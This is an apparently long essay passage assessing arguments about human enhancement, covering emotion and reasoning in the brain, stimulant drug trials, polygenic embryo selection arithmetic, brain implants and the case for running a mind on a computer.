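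Appraisal theory is also more useful to engineers than Levin's use of it suggests. Scherer (2009), in *Emotions are emergent processes*, sets out what a designer would need to build a virtual agent that displays human-like emotions and responds appropriately to people's own. *AppraisalCloudPCT* draws on Scherer's appraisal checks in a computer model of emotion for robots that work with autistic people. Displaying an emotion is not the same as having one, but a theory that breaks emotion down into a series of checks gives designers plenty to work with.

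### Emotion and control in the same brain

Levin cites neuroscientists who find that emotional state affects every area of the brain, and that processes traditionally considered cognitive can too. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory*, for example, lists working memory (holding things in mind for a few seconds), reasoning, problem-solving and emotional processing among the functions of the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead. This region also connects to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps people respond to threats.

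Smith, Lane and colleagues (2018), in *The role of medial prefrontal cortex in the working memory maintenance*, showed 26 healthy volunteers emotionally provoking images, then had them hold in mind their own emotional response, hold in mind what the image looked like, or rest. An upper region in the middle of the prefrontal cortex was more active when they held a feeling in mind than when they held a picture. A lower region was less active during both tasks than at rest. People can evidently apply working memory, a standard example of a rational capacity, to their own emotions. But brain activity differed between the two tasks, so the experiment does not support the stronger idea that the brain makes no distinction between them.

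Thinking can also reduce emotion. *Negative emotion modulates prefrontal cortex activity during a working memory task* reviews experiments in which a working-memory task reduced amygdala activity while people waited for something unpleasant, and demanding arithmetic also reduced the amygdala's response. The paper interprets these results as interactions between a "hot" emotional system and a "cold" higher one. This interpretation still treats emotion and thought as two systems, which could be separable even if they interact constantly, just as surgeons can operate on the heart or the lungs separately although the organs depend on each other.

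The interaction between emotion and cognition makes unintended effects likely. In *Neural Correlates of Opposing Effects of Emotional Distraction*, Dolcos, Iordan and colleagues (2013) showed people emotional pictures in the middle of a working-memory task. The pictures disrupted the task, but people remembered them better later. A treatment that dulled the emotional reaction might therefore improve concentration but weaken long-term memory.

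Scans show which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. Patients with brain damage provide better evidence of that.

### Damasio's patients

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a man he called Elliot, who was left with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, after surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did very well on intelligence tests, and he could list sensible ways of solving social problems that Damasio's team described. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage, and he talked about all this without distress.

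Damasio concluded that good decisions need feeling. According to his "somatic marker" hypothesis, experience links options to bodily reactions, roughly what people call gut feelings. These reactions mark some options as bad before reasoning starts, which leaves fewer to think about. On this account, Elliot couldn't decide because he lacked these reactions and had to weigh every option.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues built the Iowa gambling task to reproduce the problem in a laboratory. Players draw cards from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. Two of the decks pay $100 a card and charge $1,250 in penalties over ten cards, so ten cards lose $250. The other two pay $50 a card and charge $250, so ten cards gain $250. Healthy players usually come to prefer the decks that pay less per card, but patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the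 decks that lose money.

In a 1997 version with ten healthy players and six patients, the researchers also measured sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and started avoiding bad decks, before they could explain what was wrong with the decks. The patients never sweated in advance. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

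Later studies weakened this evidence considerably. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so gut feeling need not have come first. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players must unlearn an early preference for them. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. In the original task, these patients may have had trouble changing their minds after a good start. Other groups found that people whose spinal injuries or nerve disease had reduced the signals between body and brain did not show the ventromedial patients' deficit.

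The gambling task is therefore poor evidence that the body steers choices ahead of conscious knowledge. But it is not the only evidence. Elliot's life fell apart before he did the task, and other patients with similar damage have similar difficulties.

Elliot's case gives Levin's argument mixed support. It suggests that reasoning needs emotion to be of much use in running a life. But his test scores stayed high when his emotions faded, so the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure was separable from emotion, at least in one adult who had already learned to reason. If researchers raised only what those tests measure, they could produce more people who, like Elliot, score well but run their lives badly.

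### Side effects

Levin's account of what transhumanists want doesn't fit Bostrom well. Bostrom lists emotion among the three capacities to enhance, and he says that aspects of emotion and cognition "clearly overlap". The enhanced person he imagines grows more affectionate and still gets angry when anger "is truly justified and constructive". He describes emotional enhancement as whatever makes our emotional characters more excellent, and allows for many kinds of excellence. This is fairly close to Aristotle's ideal of harmony between reason and emotion, which Levin recommends in place of transhumanism.

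David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, is an even worse fit for the claim that transhumanists prize reason over feeling. On his website HedWeb, he tentatively predicts that superintelligent posthumans will live on "gradients of bliss" billions of times richer than anything biologically possible today. Levin's complaint about negative emotion does apply to him. Bostrom suggests that in such beings, differences between greater and lesser pleasure could serve the function that the whole range from pain to pleasure serves in us. It is unclear whether a slight drop in joy would protect anyone against danger as effectively as fear does. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they know that fire burns, but they have no signal at all, which is worse than having a pleasant one.

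The philosopher Emanuele Martinelli raises a more general doubt in *An Aristotelian Resistance Against Transhumanism* (2022), a largely favourable review of Levin's book. He asks whether transhumanism requires rational essentialism or whether most of its defenders just happen to argue that way. He thinks a transhumanist could deny that humans have any fixed essence, rational or otherwise. Most of the published response to the book seems to have come from reviewers like him rather than from the transhumanists Levin criticises.

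Transhumanists could still hope to improve the mind if they accepted that reason is not separate from emotion and body. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each dose of treatment A raises a person's reasoning score by 3 points and lowers a score for learning from danger by 2, while each dose of treatment B lowers reasoning by 1 and raises learning from danger by 4. Two doses of A and one of B would change reasoning by 2 × 3 − 1 = +5 and learning from danger by 2 × (−2) + 4 = 0. Although each treatment alone lowers one of the scores, the combination raises reasoning without lowering learning from danger.

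The method fails if every available treatment makes the same trade, because undoing the harm would also undo the gain. It also becomes much harder when there are hundreds of side effects instead of one, and when the effects of treatments don't simply add up. So integration makes improvement harder but not impossible. It also makes it harder to meet a condition that the philosopher Allen Buchanan sets on changing human nature. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Buchanan sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts of our nature if we can do so "without imperiling the good parts". With an integrated mind, researchers would have to check the good parts for each change.

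### The body

In Damasio's hypothesis, the body plays a role in making decisions. Supporters of embodied cognition go further and argue that thinking in general depends on having and moving a body. Some make only the causal claim that the body shapes how a mind develops. Others hold that bodily activity is part of thinking itself, so a brain without a body would lack part of a mind.

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports the causal claim, because it found that seeing alone was not enough for kittens to learn to use their sight. They raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, which the kittens spent in pairs in a lighted, striped cylinder. In each pair, one kitten walked around while the other rode in a basket that moved whenever the first one did, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to use their sight normally. The passengers did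 not put out their paws when a surface came near or avoid an apparent drop, though they recovered after about two days of running free.

Cases like that of Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, are a difficulty for the stronger claim. A stroke left him able to move little more than one eyelid, and he dictated a memoir by blinking. But he had grown up with a working body, and after the stroke it still supplied his brain with blood, hormones and some sensation. His case shows that an adult can think well while barely able to move, but not that a mind could develop without any movement.

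If the causal claim is true, a single superintelligent individual would need to learn by acting on things. Otherwise it might be like the kitten in the basket, with plenty of information and little idea of how to use it. Engineers could give it a robot body, or a simulated body in a simulated world, though it would then learn the simulation's mistakes as well. If the stronger claim is true, a computer with no body of any kind could not have a mind like ours, however fast it ran. It might still have some other kind of intelligence, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires.

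### Other people

Levin also objects that transhumanists emphasize the "rational self-sufficiency" of posthuman individuals. She draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thinks that belonging to a community both supports a person's rationality and is part of it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich reaches a related view by studying evolution. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans do so well because of cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out, adds a little and passes it on. Over time, this gives people techniques that none of them could have invented alone.

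One of his examples is the expedition led by Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless properly prepared. The explorers skipped steps in the preparation and probably poisoned themselves slowly while feeling full. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers weren't stupid, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what others had learned over many generations.

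Henrich also uses a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on tests about space, quantities and causes, but the children scored roughly twice as high on tests of learning from others and understanding them. Because the children were far from adult ability, the study cannot show that human brains have no other advantage. It suggests that the advantage appears early as a talent for learning from other people.

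This changes what follows from Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees. The gap between a chimpanzee and a philosopher comes from thousands of years of teaching as well as better brains. Someone with a much better brain who grew up alone on an island would not discover calculus and might not survive. An enhanced person in an ordinary society would add more to inherited knowledge than most people do, but would still depend on others for most of what she knew.

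A machine could inherit culture much more quickly than a person, because it could read more than any human has time for and its copies would not have to learn everything again. But some knowledge isn't written down, such as the feel of a surgeon's knife. Henrich also thinks that innovation depends on having many connected people who try different things. A thousand identical copies would try fewer different things than a thousand people, and they would probably all make the same mistakes. To outgrow the culture it inherited, a superintelligence would need a source of variety, perhaps from training its copies differently. It would then be more like Bostrom's collective superintelligence than a solitary genius.

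MacIntyre's claim is harder to satisfy, because he thinks belonging to a community is part of being rational, apart from anything a mind learns from it. Even so, his claim excludes only a superintelligence that has no community, not one that argues with people or with other machines.

### Machines

Levin criticizes the biological enhancement of human beings, and the evidence from scans and patients is about human brains. Her objection matters least for a faithful copy of a brain, since the copy would include the parts that produce emotion. If its owners tried to remove its fear, they would face the same side effects as a doctor removing a patient's fear, though they could keep an unedited backup.

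A machine built from scratch would have no amygdala, but it might still need something to do the job that emotions do. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in 1967 that any system with many goals and limited attention needs a way to interrupt itself when something urgent happens. He thought emotion did this for people. Elliot's trouble with his papers illustrates a related need for something that makes one option matter more than another and signals when to stop deliberating.

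Engineers can build machines that value options and rule out bad ones without having feelings. A chess program gives each position a number and stops exploring lines of play that look bad. This does some of what Damasio thought gut feelings do when people make decisions. In Legg and Hutter's formal account of intelligence, the values come from a reward signal sent by the environment.

Conversation, negotiation and comforting someone are harder cases, because the right response depends on what another person feels. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a superintelligent machine would have to do these things well. It would need an accurate model of emotions, even if it felt none. Scherer's checks are one attempt to specify such a model.

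## Raising human intelligence with drugs, genes and implants

Anyone who proposes to improve the human brain has to explain why natural selection has not already made the improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They take it seriously because even ordinary medicine is hard. Treating a disease only requires finding what broke and fixing it, yet by one account doctors did more harm than good until about 1900. Enhancement means improving a system that already works and, in the case of the brain, one that nobody understands well.

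### Three answers to the challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg think a proposed enhancement can meet the challenge in three ways.

- **Changed trade-offs.** Our ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers and were often short of food. A trait that cost them too much may be cheap now, or more useful than it was.
- **Value discordance.** Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but people want other things as well. Contraceptives pass the challenge easily for this reason.
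- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Some useful traits lie beyond what natural selection can produce. Living things cannot grow silicon chips. Other traits help only when complete, so they never spread in half-finished form. Others need more time. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%. It needs about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it, which is around 230,000 years for humans.

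Body fat is the strongest case for their method. People evolved to crave calories and store fat because food was unreliable, and in rich countries it no longer is. A drug that reduced appetite should therefore be possible without serious hidden drawbacks, and they hoped for one with technology not much better than that of 2021. They admitted that the challenge couldn't explain why decades of investment had achieved so little. In a trial published in 2021, people taking semaglutide lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2% on placebo.

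Meeting the challenge removes one reason to expect a hidden drawback, but it does not show that an enhancement will work. Intelligence is a harder case than fat, because being clever presumably helped our ancestors too. Bostrom and colleagues say that if selection has favoured a trait about as strongly as we want it, value discordance does not answer the challenge. Either one of the other two answers applies, or an apparently easy improvement probably has a large drawback that nobody has noticed.

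### What a bigger brain would cost

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. In newborns it uses around 60%, so a mother and her baby's growing brain compete for food. Upright walking limits the width of the birth canal, which limits the size of a baby's head. Babies could be born with smaller heads and grow their brains for longer afterwards, but a longer childhood was much riskier on the savannah than it is now.

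These trade-offs have changed because food is plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. Bostrom and colleagues therefore give a "green light" to hypothetical treatments that would modestly increase brain growth before birth or prolong it in infancy.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what such treatments might achieve. They report a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. If bigger brains cause all of that correlation, someone whose brain was one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average would score 0.4 × 15 = 6 IQ points higher on average. The extra tissue would raise the body's energy use by only about 2%, or some 40 kilocalories a day. By the same calculation, a gain of 60 points would require a brain twice the normal size, and nobody knows whether the relation holds that far.

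Size also slows a brain down, and modern food and surgery do not remove this constraint. A nerve fibre that conducts at ten metres a second needs 15 milliseconds to carry a signal across 15 centimetres. Doubling a brain's length, width and height would multiply its volume by eight and double the delay. Thicker fibres conduct faster, but they take up more room and push everything further apart.

### Why more memory or focus can do harm

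In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that enthusiasts wrongly assume more of any mental ability is better. They distinguish two kinds of trade-off.

Within a single task, performance often follows an upside-down U as the dose of a drug rises: it improves, peaks and then falls. Attention follows this pattern because someone who is too easily distracted cannot finish a page, while someone who is too absorbed misses the smell of burning from the kitchen. A drug that increases focus therefore helps people who start well below the peak and impairs those already near it.

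The other kind of trade-off is between tasks, when a gain in one ability causes a loss in another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria spent decades studying Solomon Shereshevsky, who could repeat long lists years after hearing them. Shereshevsky struggled to recognise faces, because he noticed how each one changed with every expression, and he found abstract ideas difficult. Similarly, mice that Princeton researchers engineered to have better memory later turned out to be more sensitive to lasting pain.

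In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement* (2013), Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh passed weak electric currents through the scalps of volunteers who were learning a new set of number symbols. Stimulating one brain area helped people learn the symbols but made them use the symbols less automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

Hills and Hertwig's argument is compatible with some enhancement. If modern life rewards focus more than life on the savannah did, the best balance between focus and competing abilities has shifted, and a drug could move us towards it. But a treatment that only shifts the balance between two abilities can do no more than bring us to the new best balance.

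### Stimulant drugs in healthy people

Healthy people who want to think better mostly turn to three prescription stimulants. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Bostrom and colleagues see a plausible reason why evolution didn't already give people the focus that the first two drugs provide. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours might not have noticed a predator, but an office worker earns a living that way. The researchers are warier of drugs that keep people awake, such as modafinil, because sleep does more than save energy. Biologists understand its other functions poorly, so nobody can say what a person loses by sleeping less.

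*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a dose of one of these drugs with a placebo. The participants were healthy, had slept normally and were mostly in their twenties. The table gives effects in standard deviations, meaning the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of people's scores.

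| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Abilities that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating what one holds in memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), suppressing a habitual response (0.27) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None found | None |

An effect of 0.21 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.12 to about the 55th. Statisticians usually call 0.2 small. The true effects could be even smaller, because Roberts and colleagues got no reply to 23 requests for missing data, and researchers are generally more likely to publish results that favour a drug.

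Other reviews broadly agree. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants, and found small but significant gains. Roberts and colleagues report that the largest gain, an effect size of 0.45, was in remembering material after a delay, and that working memory did not improve significantly. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compared caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with sleep, exercise and computer training, and concluded that the drugs were no more effective.

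Tests that are too easy may hide some of the benefit of these drugs. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* describes a trial in which the drug improved participants' sense of wellbeing but none of their test scores. Many participants already had top or near-top marks on the attention tests, which left little room for the drug to raise their scores.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, avoided this problem by setting a much harder task. They gave 40 adults aged 18 to 35 each of the three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. In each session, participants had two attempts at each of eight knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. These problems are hard, like planning a delivery route or a budget, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as options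 are added.

Participants found the best selection about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference. But on the drugs they packed slightly less value on average and worked harder. With methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem, and they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. Each move of an item into or out of the knapsack also added less value. Their first full knapsack was less like the best one, which suggests they searched more randomly.

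People who gained more per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's standing on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. Luck could explain part of this, since someone who had a good day on the placebo would probably do less well in another session, but luck alone would bring high scorers back towards the average, not below it. The result is close to what Hills and Hertwig would predict if the better performers were already near their peak.

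In a Slate article quoted in BioEdge's *Transhumanism under the microscope* (2025), Levin uses the findings on stimulants as further evidence against the idea that the mind is made up of separate compartments. Bowman and colleagues' experiment supports her on this point, because the drugs seem to have acted mainly on motivation, and thinking suffered. The experiment is weaker evidence about future drugs, because chemists developed all three of the drugs it tested for other purposes, and a century ago no weight-loss drug worked well either.

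### The arithmetic of choosing embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, of which doctors usually transfer one to the womb. Parents could choose it by polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from the summed small effects of many genetic variants. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, worked out what this might do for intelligence. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

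gain = *E*(*n*) × σ × *r*.

*E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve falls on average. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. σ is the standard deviation, among siblings, of the part of IQ that genes account for. *r* is the predictor's accuracy, measured as the correlation between its predictions and the true genetic values.

The spread among siblings follows from the heritability of IQ, the share of the variance in IQ that genetic differences account for. If that share is a half, the genetic part of IQ has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.5 = 10.6 points in the population. Siblings have half as much genetic variance as the population, so the spread among them is 10.6 × √0.5 = 7.5 points. With ten embryos and a perfect predictor, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 IQ points.

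No such predictor exists. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ among 919 young Greek men. If genes explain 50%, the accuracy of the score is √(4.3/50), or about 0.29. The formula then gives a gain of 3.4 points for ten embryos and 2.6 for five, a more typical number from one IVF cycle. When they simulated the embryos of 500 couples, they got about 3 points for ten and 2.5 for five. Almost all of the difference between this 3 and Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 therefore comes from the accuracy of the predictor.

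| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with the 2019 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a thousand only roughly doubles the gain. (Karavani and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.7, using an approximation that slightly understates it.) Quadrupling the share of variance that the score explains would also double the gain, without the many extra rounds of surgery the mother would need to produce a thousand embryos.

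These are averages, and a single child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues modelled an optimistic case in which the score explains 15% of the variance in IQ and the parents' own IQs fill in the rest of what genes can predict. Average parents who chose the best of ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125. The child would still have about a one in four chance of being below average. They also used height data from 28 large families, treating the grown siblings in each as though they had been embryos to choose from. The sibling with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, even though scores predict height much better than IQ.

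### Better scores and the companies selling them

Genetic scores become more accurate as studies include more people. Karavani and colleagues expected a study of about ten million people to raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 7 IQ points. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen had calculated a ceiling of 9 points, because common genetic variants seemed to account for at least 33% of the differences in test scores.

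That ceiling is probably too high, because embryos from one couple are siblings, and a score can predict well in the population without predicting differences between siblings. Parents with many of the variants associated with education tend to have more schooling themselves, and may also read more to their children and live near better schools. The score therefore picks up some of the effect of the home, which is no help in choosing between siblings because they share a home.

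In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev therefore considered accuracy within families. By that measure, existing scores explained about 4.9% of the variance in IQ. He estimated that the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points with the best score this kind of study could produce. By the formula above, a 6-point gain corresponds to a score explaining about 14% of the variance.

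Companies began selling embryo selection for intelligence before the science was settled. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* reported that one firm offered to rank embryos by predicted education, household income and cognitive ability. In October 2024 the Guardian published undercover recordings in which staff of the American company Heliospect Genomics said that choosing among ten embryos could add more than six IQ points. A gain that large would require a score at about Gusev's ceiling. Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began selling embryo reports that include IQ in the summer of 2025. Herasight says it has tested its score on siblings, which is the right test, but the company ran the test itself.

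No one has checked the results of polygenic embryo screening in the children themselves. The 2025 review *Foretelling the Future* describes the screening as still experimental, with most of the data coming from models. The first child known to have come from an embryo screened this way was born in 2020 and is too young for an adult IQ test. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects the practice to spread anyway because parents want it, and suggests that policymakers consider prohibiting it, with possible exceptions later for serious diseases that begin late in life.

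Embryo selection meets the evolutionary challenge more easily than any other proposal, since every embryo is a child the couple might have had anyway. However, genetic variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but higher risk of autism and anorexia, so choosing for IQ would slightly raise those two risks. Parents who select for several traits at once also gain less in each. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone.

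In the same Slate article, Levin objects to genetic enhancement because she thinks transhumanists give genes too large a role. She draws on developmental systems theory, according to which an organism develops through constant interaction between genes and everything else, and no single factor controls the process. This is a good reason to distrust promises of a gene for kindness. It is a weaker objection to selection, which can work without genes controlling development. A dairy farmer can breed cows for milk without knowing how any gene works, as long as the calves grow up in conditions like those in which the farmer measured their relatives. Karavani and colleagues similarly warn that the effects of genetic variants may differ between times and places.

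Gene editing would not be limited to the variants the parents carry. But the first common variants linked to cognitive performance each had an effect of only about 0.3 IQ points, so a gain of 30 points would take about a hundred successful edits. Also, most variants in a polygenic score are only markers located near the variants that affect cognitive performance, so editing them would do nothing.

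### Selecting again and again

The larger hopes for genetics depend on repeated embryo selection. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains a proposal that Shulman first described in 2009. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those from different embryos to make a new generation, and then select again. No one would be born between rounds, so many generations of breeding could take a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up. In theory, this could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations.

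Choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect predictor would add about 11.5 IQ points per round, or about 58 over five rounds. With the 2019 score, five rounds would add about 17. Both totals are too high, because each round reduces the genetic variation left to select from and shuffles the chromosomes, which separates the markers in the score from the variants they stand for. The score would need recalibrating against living people, which would take twenty years because they would first have to grow up.

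Selective breeding can carry an animal far beyond its original range. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders raised the growth rate of broiler chickens more than fourfold by repeatedly picking birds that had slightly more of many ordinary variants, not by finding a special gene for size. Nearly everyone carries many variants that slightly lower IQ and many that slightly raise it, so there is no obvious genetic reason why someone couldn't have far more of the favourable ones than anyone has now. This is the strongest evidence that biology allows radical enhancement, meaning a capacity far beyond the highest any human has reached.

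Selective breeding has also left modern broiler chickens with serious leg and heart problems, and Karavani and colleagues cite health damage in dairy cattle. Breeders could at least see each generation of birds grow up before choosing the next, whereas in the laboratory version the child would be the first person to live with the combined effect of five or ten rounds of selection.

The technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese biologists made mouse eggs this way in 2016 and got healthy pups, but by 2018 they had made only early precursors of human eggs. In September 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon tried another method. They put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and made them shed half their chromosomes. After fertilisation, about 9% of the 82 eggs developed for the usual five or six days, and all had abnormal chromosomes. Shulman and Bostrom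 expected embryo selection in ordinary IVF to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, and thought very large changes would be possible only with eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

### Implants

Brain implants seem to meet the evolutionary challenge most simply, because no animal could have grown a silicon chip. But Bostrom and colleagues say the designer must also check that natural selection could not have produced the ability the chip provides. If more nerve tissue could have given us the same ability, we still need to know why we didn't evolve it.

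Human trials of brain implants have so far aimed to restore lost abilities. In January 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put a device with 1,024 electrodes into the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. He could soon move a cursor and play chess by thought, although many of the electrode threads slipped out of his brain in the first weeks. By September 2025 twelve people had the implant. A team at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of a man with motor neurone disease. In 2024 they reported that a computer could turn his attempts to speak into text with 97.5% of the words correct. He managed about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

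A few experiments come closer to enhancement, including one by Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) on 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers trained a program to recognise when a patient was about to fail to memorise a word, and stimulated the brain at those moments. The patients recalled about 15% more words. People with epilepsy often have poor memories, though, so the experiment does not show that stimulation would help a healthy person.

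In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) argue that connecting the brain directly to a computer would not let it keep up with the machine. Many enthusiasts think it would, because they see bandwidth as the main problem. A computer can send billions of bits a second, while a person can only type or talk. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They get similar figures for very different activities. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which takes about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits a second.

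The senses take in far more, about a billion bits a second by their estimate, so the bottleneck is inside the brain. If they are right, an implant with a faster connection would still carry only the same 10 bits a second. Arbaugh's results fit this quite well. Neuralink measured his cursor control at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its staff using a mouse.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that the figure of 10 bits a second leaves out the unconscious work of controlling the body, and that the brain handles much more. A person walking over rocks, for example, makes constant small corrections that no typing test would record. The extra capacity may help someone who wants to control a robotic arm smoothly, but it is less help to someone who wants to think faster, since Zheng and Meister's examples measure deliberate thought.

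An implant could still add abilities that need little communication, such as doing long division or looking up a name. A phone already does both, and Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from computers outside the body, without surgery. Loading knowledge directly into the brain is harder still, because each brain stores what it learns in its own pattern of connections, with no common format to copy. The remaining possibility is an implant that does most of the thinking and passes the person the results, but that would require a machine of superhuman intelligence to exist first.

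### Small gains and radical ones

The drug trials and implants do not support the case for radical enhancement. The largest average effects of drugs in healthy people are a fraction of a standard deviation, and the best implants only partly restore ordinary performance in disabled people. Single-round embryo selection would not take anyone beyond the human range either. Even with a perfect predictor, average parents choosing the best of ten embryos would have a child with an expected IQ of 111 or 112, and about a fifth of people already score higher.

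Small gains could matter if many people had them. If everyone's IQ rose by 3 points, the share of people above 145 would almost double, from about 0.13% to 0.26%. A rise of 11.5 points would multiply it by more than nine. A society with that many exceptionally able people might make discoveries much faster, even if none of them were cleverer than the cleverest people alive now. But embryo selection could produce such a rise only if nearly all parents used IVF. Schooling, nutrition and other changes in how people live have had effects of the same size. The political scientist James Flynn showed that average scores in many countries rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which is as much in ten years as selection using the 2019 embryo scores could add in a generation.

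The evolutionary challenge also becomes harder to meet as the proposed gain grows. Millions of people have lived well with an IQ of 130, but nobody has lived with a brain several standard deviations beyond the human record, so there are no healthy examples to show that its drawbacks are tolerable. Breeding experiments make such a brain plausible, but each attempt would take a generation to evaluate, and the enhanced children would need as long to grow up before they could help design the next generation.

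## The mind as a program that could run on another material

Drugs, genes and implants all leave the living brain in place, with its slow fibres and need for sleep. Transhumanists who want to go further often propose moving the mind out of living tissue by running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. That would work only if a mind can run on a computer. People defend this idea under three names, which mean different things.

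*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state usually results from injury and leads to distress, wincing and efforts to make it stop. An octopus could be in pain if some state inside it played this role, even though its nervous system is very unlike ours.

*Computationalism* is the more specific view that these inner processes are computations, so that thinking amounts to running some sort of program. A functionalist can reject this. If neurons did something that no computer could calculate, as Penrose believes, mental states would still have their causal roles, but no program could fill them.

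*Substrate independence*, the thesis that a mind depends on its organisation rather than its material, follows fairly directly from computationalism, because the same program can run on different machines. But a mind that does not need living tissue could still need some device other than a digital computer. The thesis can be about what a mind can do or about whether it has experiences, and someone who hopes to live on as an upload needs it to hold for both.

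### The emulation argument

Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) sets out the case for copying a brain in three premises. He uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents this.

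The first premise rests on biology. Every organ seems to be a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and Chalmers sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. Anyone who denies this would have to hold that something non-physical changes what neurons do. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical affects neurons.

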